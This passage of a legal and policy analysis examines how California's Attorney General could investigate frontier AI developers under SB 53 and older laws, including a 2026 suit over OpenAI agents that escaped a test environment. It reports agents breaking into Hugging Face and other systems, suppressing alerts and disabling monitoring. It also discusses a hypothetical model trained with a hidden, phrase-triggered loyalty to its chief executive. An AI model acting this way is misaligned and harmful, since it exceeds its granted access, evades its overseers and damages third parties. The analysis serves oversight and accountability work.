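In the invented case of the chief executive who orders a hidden loyalty, the researcher gives the Attorney General the date and name of the training run. The state would first have to show that SB 53 covers the company, which depends on how much computing the company used. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the act's definitions, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. For now, the Attorney General would probably need the company's computing records or an employee who had seen them.

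The next step is to read the training logs, which typically record the data and settings used in a run, who started it and when the system saved copies of the model. A careful analyst could compare the logs with the approvals the company's framework requires. Finding the data that taught the model the loyalty would be much harder, because the company could have mixed a few hundred examples into millions of documents. The researcher could save investigators weeks by naming the file that contains them.

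If the model's loyalty appears only when the chief executive types a particular phrase, ordinary tests will probably miss it, so a clean result wouldn't clear the company. Experts would want to compare copies of the model from before and after the suspicious training run. The comparison takes powerful computers, and the company would object to letting the weights leave its building. A judge might have the tests done on the company's machines while outside experts watch. SB 53 provides for a plan to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but only if legislators fund it.

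Judging a company's own evaluation takes a different skill. Suppose a summary sent to Cal OES reports that a model failed a test of whether it could help with biological weapons. The model may have failed because the testers gave it too few attempts or withheld software tools it would normally have. They may also have tested an earlier version. Every sentence in the summary could be true and still mislead a reader without technical training.

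Lawyers know how to question witnesses, but they may not recognise a technically evasive answer. For example, an engineer could truthfully deny that the company trained a model to favour anyone if the favouritism came from hidden instructions added after training. An expert sitting next to the lawyer could suggest asking about such instructions.

The state could probably divide the work as follows:

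| Task | State employees | Hired experts | Federal bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare approvals and access logs with the framework | Yes, with some training | Could explain the company's systems | Rarely needed |
| Find suspicious training data | Unlikely without help | Yes | Possibly |
| Test a model for a hidden loyalty | Unlikely | Yes, with access to the model | Possibly, with access to the model |
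| Judge a test for help with weapons | Unlikely | Partly, as some knowledge is classified | Probably the best choice |
| Question engineers | Yes | Could suggest questions | The FBI, in a federal criminal case |

### Consultants, federal bodies and auditors

The Department of Justice routinely hires experts, and it included consultants in its SB 53 estimate. Independent experts would be harder to find, because many of the people who understand the largest models work for the developers, used to work for them or test models for them under contract. A testing firm that helped the state against one developer might lose business from the others. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect these firms from retaliation for taking part in a government investigation. University researchers have less to lose, but fewer of them have worked on models this large.

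Each expert who reads an insider's report might reveal or guess who wrote it. The Attorney General could reduce that risk by giving experts only the technical passages, or by asking them about the company's records without mentioning the report.

Federal bodies have expertise that California would struggle to buy. The national laboratories employ nuclear weapons scientists, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. California can ask these bodies for help but can't require it.

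Private auditors may become another source of help. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill. That version would have had auditors enrol through the state's Government Operations Agency, and would have set minimum standards for AI audits under any state law. Enrolment could give the Attorney General a list of auditors to contact. But SB 53 doesn't require audits, so such standards alone wouldn't make a frontier developer hire an auditor. California laws signed in September normally take effect on the following 1 January, and some of their duties can start later, so neither law is likely to help with a report that arrives in 2026.

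Auditors also depend on what a company shows them. The chief executive who hid separate computers from his own monitoring team would probably hide them from an auditor too, and the auditor might never look for them unless the engineer had already reported them to the state.

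## How the Attorney General has dealt with OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

Rob Bonta's office reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for about a year and obtained a signed agreement in October 2025. It has apparently taken no public action on a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 in February 2026. In November 2026, the office sued OpenAI under laws older than SB 53, four months after the company admitted that its models had hacked another company. All three matters began with public information, so they are only indirect evidence of how the office would treat a confidential report about a company's leaders.

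### The review of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In September 2024, Reuters reported that the company would move control of its main business to a for-profit public-benefit corporation. According to The Markup (2025), Bloomberg was reporting by November that OpenAI was in talks with Attorney General Bonta's office. Bonta had leverage because he supervises charitable assets in California, as did Delaware's Attorney General, Kathleen Jennings, because OpenAI is chartered in her state. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reported that the two could complicate or even halt the plan.

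Other groups wanted Bonta to use that leverage more forcefully than he did. The San Francisco Foundation announced that more than fifty organisations had petitioned him to halt the conversion until he calculated the full market value of the nonprofit's assets. They valued the assets at up to $300 billion and wanted OpenAI to transfer that amount to independent nonprofits.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, asked the Attorney General's office to join his lawsuit against the company. The office refused in April 2025, saying that Musk hadn't shown how joining would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. He had led a $97 billion bid for control of the company that February. Musk's lawyer answered that the office had misunderstood the bid, according to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's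 lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). An insider would probably face questions about motive too, especially after leaving for a rival.

OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control the next month. In a letter dated 15 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that the nonprofit would stay in charge, a decision that followed talks with both attorneys general. Bonta got the largest concession of the review without suing, about six months after the talks became public.

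It's hard to tell whether former employees' warnings helped. Page Hedley and nine other former OpenAI employees had written to both attorneys general in April, a few weeks before the company changed course. But charities, unions and Musk were pressing for much the same thing, and the office had been talking to OpenAI for months. The letter is some evidence that former staff can strengthen a public campaign. It relied mostly on charity law and OpenAI's founding promises, so it is very little evidence about what happens to secret information.

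Safety became a larger part of the review in September 2025, after families blamed ChatGPT for several deaths. Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*, and then wrote that the company and its industry were "not where they need to be" on safety. They demanded more information about OpenAI's precautions. Bonta left the method to the company, telling The San Francisco Standard, "We're interested in the outcome." He said he expected a response in days or weeks, and mentioned fines and criminal prosecution as options if OpenAI kept putting children at risk.

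Later that month Bonta said he was encouraged after talking directly with chief executive Sam Altman, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Talking to a company's leaders is a sensible way to get a product fixed quickly, but it would be a bad way to begin investigating an engineer's accusation that those leaders had planted a hidden loyalty in a model, because it would warn them. Bonta could start with a subpoena or a search warrant instead, but the 2025 review contains no example of his office bypassing a company's leaders.

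### What OpenAI agreed to, and how the state could enforce it

Bonta announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 28 October 2025. In it, the company accepted several limits on how it would be run:

- OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, keeps control of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company, and can appoint and remove its directors.
- A safety and security committee under the foundation reviews models and can hold back a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the for-profit's board but can observe its meetings.
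- On questions of safety and security, the for-profit's directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' returns.
- OpenAI stays in California.

The coalition didn't get the transfer of assets to independent nonprofits that it had asked for. Bonta did get a committee inside the company with the authority to stop a release, which SB 53 doesn't provide. But the committee is OpenAI's, and the state can't give it orders.

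The agreement is binding, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting. If OpenAI broke it, Bonta could presumably ask a judge to order the company to comply. That should be easier than a public nuisance case, because he would mainly have to prove what OpenAI promised and what it did. Damages would be a weak remedy, since the state loses little money when a committee skips a review. He could also use charity law against the foundation, although a California court might leave some questions to Delaware.

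Bonta would first have to find out about the breach. If executives withheld test results from Kolter's committee, outsiders would see only that a model had come out on schedule, so an employee might be his only source. This resembles the hypothetical case in which leaders conceal a model's capabilities from their board. At OpenAI, the agreement gives the state an additional reason to act.

Section 1102.5 may not protect the employee, however, because it covers reports of violated statutes, rules and regulations, and a promise to the Attorney General is none of these. A covered employee could argue that the concealment also violated the company's frontier AI framework. Anyone else would do better to describe it as a misuse of charitable assets or a deception of customers, if the facts allow, than as a breach of the memorandum alone.

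In May 2026, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. Teri Olle, whose organisation belongs to the coalition, said in a statement published by the Economic Security Project that it would remain a "potential liability" for investors until he intervened.

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition also wrote to Bonta's office about what it called "evidence of self-dealing" by OpenAI's leaders, ArcaMax reported. Altman, Greg Brockman, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that did business with OpenAI. The coalition argued that this triggered both OpenAI's disclosure policy and the state's rules for approving such deals. Nobody has proved the accusation, and Bonta apparently hasn't responded to it in public. It is the closest known parallel to a report against a company's own leaders, but it concerns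 money, and the coalition learned of the shareholdings from a federal securities filing.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required at that risk level. The safeguards were meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. If the group was right, OpenAI violated its own framework, and SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for that.

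OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. According to Fortune, the company read its framework as requiring these safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own over long periods. OpenAI said it had concluded from indirect tests and its internal experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The Midas Project had the better argument about the wording, which OpenAI could have clarified before the release. But OpenAI was in a stronger position on evidence, because the group was working from published documents and the company held the facts that could settle the dispute: what the tests measured, when the experts gave their view, and whether any of them disagreed. Someone who attended the experts' discussion could tell the Attorney General whether OpenAI had applied its interpretation before the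 release or come up with it afterwards. No such person has come forward publicly.

The allegation was the first prominent public claim that a company had broken SB 53, and only the Attorney General could have taken it to court under the act. His office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Nine months later, it had apparently announced nothing about the allegation.

That silence may mean that the office investigated and found no violation, or that it is still investigating. It may also reflect a lack of staff, since the accusation arrived in the six months before the state's SB 53 funding began, when the office had no new staff for the work. But the office doesn't always follow its policy of neither confirming nor denying investigations, since Bonta announced his next OpenAI investigation himself.

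### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their usual refusals for the test and was running it in an environment that was supposed to be closed. Hundreds of AI agents running on the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it before OpenAI did. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its models had carried out the attack.

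Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack is central to the state's case. The company called it "unprecedented", Common Dreams reported at the time. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to talk of "rogue" models, because OpenAI had given them the task and the access. In the complaint, Attorney General Bonta likewise dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI. He alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, partly because OpenAI had itself warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

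He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring a sign is a very different failure from missing it, because somebody must have noticed the sign first. A dated message from an engineer to a manager could change the accusation from poor monitoring to a decision by a particular person. It could also show that nobody senior ever heard of the problem.

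### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI's admission, though he said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 or 30 September. The exact date is unclear because his office announced the subpoena overnight between 30 September and 1 October and gave the date only as "yesterday". The subpoena covered the hack and other cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

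The wider scope probably reflects a disclosure OpenAI had made the week before. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that OpenAI had disclosed unexpected interactions between its agents and the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it looked forward to giving Bonta's office information about the incident and its response.

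Bonta sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI admitted its role and about seven weeks after the subpoena, which is fast for a case of this size. The complaint lists eight lawyers under his name, as many people as the state funded for all of the department's SB 53 work. The office can evidently staff an AI case when it wants to.

The state's speed in this case is weaker evidence of how quickly it could act on an insider's report, because OpenAI had already published much of the information the state needed. A chief executive who was secretly training a model to obey him would not publish such information. By September, OpenAI had published a technical report on the hack and an independent report that it had commissioned. Bonta's lawyers continued to use the company's publications after that. The Associated Press reported that Bonta cites OpenAI's statement in early October that agents inside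 the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report from a month later which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

### The 80 incidents and the missing answers

According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office's announcement, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), gives the number as "at least 80". Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

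These versions differ in more than the count, because a loss of control isn't necessarily an attack on someone else. As IBTimes UK notes, the 80 are cases the company reported, and nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The complaint describes more serious incidents, in which agents allegedly got into databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, they allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. Agents also allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

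Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it responded to his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also alleges that it refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents it knew of. He refers to subpoenas in the plural, so there was at least one besides the one his office announced.

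OpenAI disputes Bonta's account and says it has engaged constructively with his office. A judge may eventually decide who is right. If Bonta's account is accurate, the state got so little in seven weeks about a hack reported around the world that it would have a much harder time investigating a scheme only a few executives knew about. An employee's list of records would help, because a company can't easily claim to have handed over everything when the state can name a file it left out.

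Bonta doesn't appear to have asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas before he sued. The lawsuit also lets his lawyers seek the same material through discovery.

### What the state claims and what it wants

Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading customers and the public about its safeguards and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. His other claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because its danger outweighs its value to society.

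In the first claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. Usually only insiders can see such policies and how staff applied them. If a judge accepts the claim, the state might make similar use of information from an employee at any developer who sees a gap between the company's public assurances and its practices.

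The Attorney General wants the court to order OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and any profits it made from the conduct. Those profits would be hard to calculate because a company doesn't sell its internal tests, but the state might argue that skimping on safeguards let OpenAI release products sooner.

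None of the reported requests would shut down a model, stop OpenAI from training new ones or remove an executive. The suit names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants, so for now no individual leader risks a personal penalty. The complaint criticizes leadership in general terms, blaming "an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. It leaves room for up to 100 more defendants, and Bonta could add individuals if the evidence implicated them.

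### How large the penalty could be

At $2,500 for each violation, 80 incidents come to $200,000. Bonta wants that amount from each defendant, so the total for the two named organisations could be $400,000. Both sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size, so whether the penalty matters to it depends largely on what a judge counts as a violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum, one defendant | Maximum, both |
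|---|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each customer who saw a misleading statement (invented number) | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

The last row shows why the claim about misleading statements should be taken seriously. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, according to Insurance Journal, so a million is a small fraction of the people who might have seen a safety assurance. In the Johnson & Johnson case, penalties counted per misleading communication totaled about $302 million after an appeal. A judge is still very unlikely to impose billions of dollars here, because the state would have to show which statements misled people and how many of them reached the public, and the judge can set a penalty well below $2,500 for each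 violation.

SB 53 would have allowed a larger penalty for each violation. If Bonta could prove that OpenAI broke its framework once in each of the 80 incidents, the maximum penalty under that act would be $80 million. He probably couldn't, because a loss of control doesn't by itself show that a company departed from its framework.

### Whether SB 53 or an employee's report played a part

The complaint's cover cites the Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) and the public nuisance law (section 3494 of the Civil Code). SB 53 isn't one of the two claims, and press accounts of the suit don't mention a claim under it either. Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 as one of the unlawful acts behind his unfair-competition claim without citing the act on the cover, or he could ask to amend the complaint later. None of the state's reported requests is for SB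 53's $1 million penalties.

The Attorney General had practical reasons to rely on the older laws. He can ask for an injunction under them, while under SB 53 he can seek only a fine. Cal OES had already told legislators that the hack didn't meet the threshold for a reportable incident, which would have made a claim about late reporting awkward. SB 53's ban on false statements is also narrower than the Unfair Competition Law. The first big state lawsuit over a frontier developer's loss of control appears not to rely on SB 53, although legislators wrote that act for frontier developers.

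Nothing public shows that a confidential report from an employee started the case or supplied evidence for it. The complaint does quote current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Bonta uses this prediction about the industry's speed to argue that the danger is urgent, but it doesn't describe an incident.

An employee may still have helped Bonta's office in private. The office would have good reason to hide such a source, and a complaint doesn't have to explain how the state learned each fact. But most of what Bonta alleges could have come from OpenAI's reports, disclosures and answers to his office, so there's no need to assume a hidden source.

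The office now wants to hear from insiders. When it announced the subpoena, it asked for information about the hack or "any similar cybersecurity incidents or risks", which would include information from an employee at another developer. The Los Angeles Times reported that the office repeated the appeal when it sued. This is encouraging for someone who has seen a model escape its test environment. The office didn't mention misconduct by executives in either appeal, and an employee who responds should still check whether the law protects the report.

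### OpenAI's reply and the case so far

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to "single out" the company for a problem that all the leading labs had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said that since July OpenAI had published the technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI is right that other companies have had similar problems, and Anthropic has disclosed intrusions by its own models. But Bonta said at a conference in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Being the first company sued is also rarely a defence, since prosecutors have to bring their first case against someone.

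A better version of OpenAI's objection is that the lawsuit may convince other developers that it is safer to count fewer incidents or describe them more vaguely. OpenAI told the state about more than 80 losses of control, and the state put that number near the front of its complaint. Bonta can answer that he is also suing over what OpenAI held back. Both points make employees more important to the state, because employees can reveal incidents that a company has decided not to count.

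No court had ruled on the claims by 22 November, when Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter. He wrote that the company "disregarded red flags," as quoted in Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. California gives a defendant 30 days after receiving a lawsuit to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer may not come until mid-December or later. OpenAI could first ask the judge to dismiss the claims by arguing that the alleged conduct, even if it happened, isn't a public nuisance or unfair competition.

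## Attorneys general of several states acting together

Bonta can ask other states' attorneys general to join an investigation that starts with an insider's report. Such coalitions have won very large settlements, but they are slow. Almost five years passed between Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook and a settlement with its parent company, Meta. SB 53 probably doesn't authorise Bonta to send an employee's report to New York or Illinois, though other California law may let him share the evidence he collects.

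### How a joint investigation works

Each attorney general's powers come from their own state's law, so a coalition has only the powers of its members. A few lead offices usually read the documents, question witnesses and negotiate with the company, while the others contribute money or staff and decide later whether to sue. Eight states led the investigation of Meta: California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont, according to the Associated Press' *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026).

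The offices normally sign a common-interest agreement, which lets them exchange evidence and legal analysis without losing the right to withhold it from the company. In *OXY Resources California LLC v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeal court treated such an agreement as a way to preserve an existing privilege, not to create one. If California's privileges for informers and official information don't cover an insider's letter, an agreement with other states won't protect it.

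One office can serve a subpoena for the whole group, or each can serve its own. A single subpoena suits a company that would rather answer once. If the company refuses, each state has to rely on its own courts and subpoena law. The offices can also split the cost of experts, which would be particularly useful in an AI case because few people can test a model for a hidden loyalty.

States can sue together if they share a federal claim. In 2023, 29 states jointly accused Meta of breaking the federal law on children's online privacy, which state attorneys general can enforce. Nine other attorneys general sued in their own states. The federal trial also covered consumer-protection claims from only four states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Meta reaches $16.68B settlement over social media harms to children*. No comparable federal law lets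 states sue over the safety of frontier models, so states acting together against an AI company would probably have to file separate cases in state courts.

A company can settle with all the states at once, but any state can refuse the terms. Texas made its own deal with Meta for more than $1 billion (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)). Florida helped lead the investigation but isn't listed as a participating state in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

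### Frances Haugen and the case against Meta

Haugen was a product manager at Facebook who copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to federal securities regulators, Congress and The Wall Street Journal. In October of that year, her lawyer said he had also shared some with the attorneys general of California, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee and Vermont. All five offices helped lead the multistate investigation.

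| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | The Wall Street Journal begins publishing stories based on the documents |
| October 2021 | Haugen identifies herself and testifies to the Senate |
| November 2021 | The states announce their investigation |
| October 2023 | The states sue Meta |
| 2024 | The judge refuses to dismiss the federal case |
| June 2026 | The judge refuses to end it without a trial |
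| 18 August 2026 | The trial begins in Oakland |
| 26 August 2026 | Meta settles, and the judge approves the deal the same day |

The states opened their investigation within about two months but took nearly two more years to sue, then waited almost three years for a trial. In that time, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026), Meta lost a motion to dismiss and a request for judgment without trial, and another court threw out its late appeal. New Jersey alone spent "thousands of hours" on the investigation.

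It's unclear how much the states relied on Haugen's copies. The Associated Press credits newspaper reports in 2021 with prompting the investigation, and the first of those reports drew on her documents. But once the investigation was open, the states could demand Meta's own copies, along with records she had never seen. Documents obtained this way are better evidence because the company can't easily claim they are fake or incomplete. At the trial, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the jury that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety. Haugen's documents probably did more to show the states that the evidence existed than to prove the case.

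Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to limit how teenagers use Instagram and Facebook, without admitting wrongdoing. About $12 billion is guaranteed, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar rules. California expects to receive $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion over ten years.

The settlement also lets the states monitor Meta through an independent auditor, who can question staff, inspect systems and raw data, and take concerns directly to a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. A similar arrangement at an AI company could help the states learn whether executives were bypassing its safeguards.

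The committee may be too small for that job. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), panellist Matthew Lawrence wanted a well-funded agency with about a hundred staff who knew which questions to ask. He warned that when regulators lack that expertise, the companies they oversee tend to end up steering them. The risk would be at least as great with frontier AI, where independent experts are scarce.

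A single state can get a large judgment without waiting for a coalition. New Mexico sued Meta on its own, and in March 2026 a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million. In August a judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. The two awards total roughly $440 per New Mexico resident, while California's share of the settlement is at most about $53 per resident. New Mexico could still lose some or all of the money on appeal, a risk California avoided by settling.

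Newspapers reported on Haugen's documents, so every attorney general in the country could read about them. A covered employee's SB 53 report to Bonta, by contrast, goes only to his office, so other states won't know about it unless he tells them.

### What a coalition adds to one warning, and what it costs

A coalition's most obvious benefit is more staff. If ten other states each lent three people to a joint investigation, they would add 30 to the eight that California funded for SB 53. The company would also find it harder to exhaust the states with motions and appeals.

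Other states have legal claims that California may lack. Florida, which on 1 June 2026 became the first state to sue OpenAI, treated ChatGPT as a defective product (The Next Web, 2026). If the insider accuses OpenAI's leaders, California's most useful partner is probably Delaware, where the company is incorporated. California and Delaware could move much faster than a coalition of 42 states.

Most states have a law against deceiving consumers, so several states can sue over the same false public promise. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times. If an insider proved that a company had made such a statement while its leaders secretly trained a model to obey them, several states could argue that the company had misled its customers. The company would answer that the statement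 was a belief about the future, not a promise about its product. A specific claim about who can change a model would be much easier to disprove.

Suing jointly also gives attorneys general political cover. OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out would be less convincing if Republican and Democratic attorneys general had sued together.

The main drawback of acting together is delay, because lawyers in every office have to agree on what to demand, what to plead and what to accept. Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* reports that 55 attorneys general signed a $7.4 billion opioid settlement with Purdue Pharma and the Sackler family in 2025 after a six-year lawsuit, which was even longer than the Meta settlement took. A long case could still win money and new rules years after a power grab, but it wouldn't stop one that took six months.

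The states also have to compromise with each other and with the company. Before the Meta trial, the four states suggested they were seeking about $200 billion in penalties, more than ten times what Meta agreed to pay the whole coalition. Alissa Cooper, another member of Hendrix's panel, argued that the settlement missed the central problem, the algorithms that keep people on the apps. The settlement also ended the trial before chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. In a case about a power grab, having the chief executive testify under oath might be one of the main reasons to sue, and a settlement could prevent that testimony.

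The worst risk for the insider is exposure. If 42 offices each gave the letter to two lawyers and an assistant, 126 more people would read it. Some of them might later work for the company or its law firm. News of confidential investigations also leaks. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported on a joint subpoena to OpenAI before any of the states had announced it, though either the states or OpenAI could have leaked the news.

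Bonta can avoid much of this by waiting to invite other states until he has the company's own documents. He could use the letter to decide which records to subpoena, and go to court alone if the danger is urgent. Most of the coalition would never need to see the letter or know who wrote it.

### What coalitions have done about AI companies

States have sent letters to AI companies, subpoenaed them and sued them. A state can ask for almost anything in a letter, but the company can legally ignore most of it. A subpoena requires the company to produce evidence, and a judge can enforce it. In a suit, the state asks a judge for a remedy, such as money or an order to change a practice. News reports often describe all three as the states "taking action", so an insider should check which one a state has used before assuming that the state has any evidence.

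| Date | Action | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Letter to AI companies about chatbots and children | More than 40 attorneys general |
| December 2025 | Letter warning AI companies about harmful chatbot responses | 42 attorneys general |
| January 2026 | Letter to xAI about sexualised images made by Grok | About 35 attorneys general |
| June 2026 | Subpoena to OpenAI about the safety of users | Reportedly 42 states |
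| 3 August 2026 | Letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack | 15 attorneys general |
| 24 August 2026 | Announcement of a subpoena to OpenAI about the hack | Alabama |
| 14 October 2026 | Suits against OpenAI | Eight states, filing separately |

Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, led the December 2025 letter, which went to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google, among others (*OpenAI Faces Multistate Regulatory Probe and Florida Lawsuit*). In January 2026, Bonta opened California's own investigation of xAI over Grok without waiting for the coalition.

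The June 2026 subpoena, which New York's attorney general reportedly sent, was a bigger step because it could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe* described it as apparently a way to gather information, not a formal accusation. The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general for details and got no replies (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

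After the Hugging Face hack, 15 Republican attorneys general signed a letter to Altman, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Bonta, a Democrat, did not sign it. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including any "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about extra safeguards for testing. If an engineer had warned a manager in June that the test environment was insecure, deleting that warning after the letter arrived could lead to court sanctions in a later case.

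The 15 attorneys general also demanded in their letter that OpenAI protect all its personnel from punishment for reporting "unlawful or harmful activities", which covers far more reports than SB 53 protects. The letter can't create employment rights, so an engineer whom OpenAI fired for such a report would still need a statute to rely on. But it would make it hard for the company to claim it hadn't thought about retaliation.

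Finally, they demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of test that had led to the hack until it could show that such tests were safe to run. This is close to what someone warning about a dangerous model might want, but OpenAI was free to refuse unless a judge ordered it to comply. Alabama followed up within three weeks, when the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena for evidence that the company had broken the state's consumer-protection laws.

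In October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states shared lawyers and that long passages of the complaints were identical, although each state filed in its own courts. Six of the eight had signed the August letter. Sharing the drafting saves each state most of the work of writing a complaint and lets it keep control of its case, but eight judges could reach different conclusions about the same conduct.

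Those suits are mostly about the safety of ChatGPT's users, especially children, and the collection of children's data. They also cite the Hugging Face hack, and Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Whistleblowers have some part in the suits. Bernard and Hendrix report that multiple whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs had indicated that OpenAI should know its products were dangerous. Their warnings concerned products and rushed testing, not leaders seeking power for themselves.

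California is not known to have joined any coalition of states over the hack. Bonta sued alone in November, when at least eight other states already had cases against the company, according to the Associated Press. The states could still cooperate informally, for example by sharing experts, but their claims overlap only partly and they sued in different courts.

### Whether California may share an SB 53 report with another state

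Section 22757.13(e) lists recipients for covered employees' reports, and only "appropriate state agencies" could include another state's officials. A lawyer for New York or Illinois could argue that any state's attorney general heads a state agency. SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally would support that argument, as would the act's purpose, since frontier models can cause harm far outside California.

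The narrower reading is more likely to be right. When a California statute refers to state agencies without further explanation, it normally means California's own. "The Legislature" and "the governor" in the same list must mean California's. The drafters named the federal government separately to include officials from outside the state, and they could have named other states too.

California Government Code section 11180.5 allows agencies of California, another state or the United States to assist in an investigation at the Attorney General's request. It also lets him disclose information he has acquired in the investigation if the other agency agrees to keep it confidential. If he subpoenas a company's access logs after reading an insider's letter, he could probably share the logs with New York under this section. It is less clear whether he could share the letter itself, because he received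 it before the investigation began.

A company might argue that section 22757.13(e) lists everyone who may receive a report and so forbids sending one to anyone else. The Attorney General could reply that the section lists who "may" get a report but doesn't ban sending it to others, and that SB 53 leaves his older powers in place. No court is known to have decided the question. A cautious official would withhold the employee's letter and either share the company's records or suggest which records New York should request.

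The rule is different for someone who calls the state whistleblower hotline. The "appropriate government authority" that receives a referred call doesn't have to be a California agency and could be another state's attorney general. But California can't easily enforce the hotline's confidentiality rule against officials in New York or Illinois, whose files are subject to their own states' public records laws.

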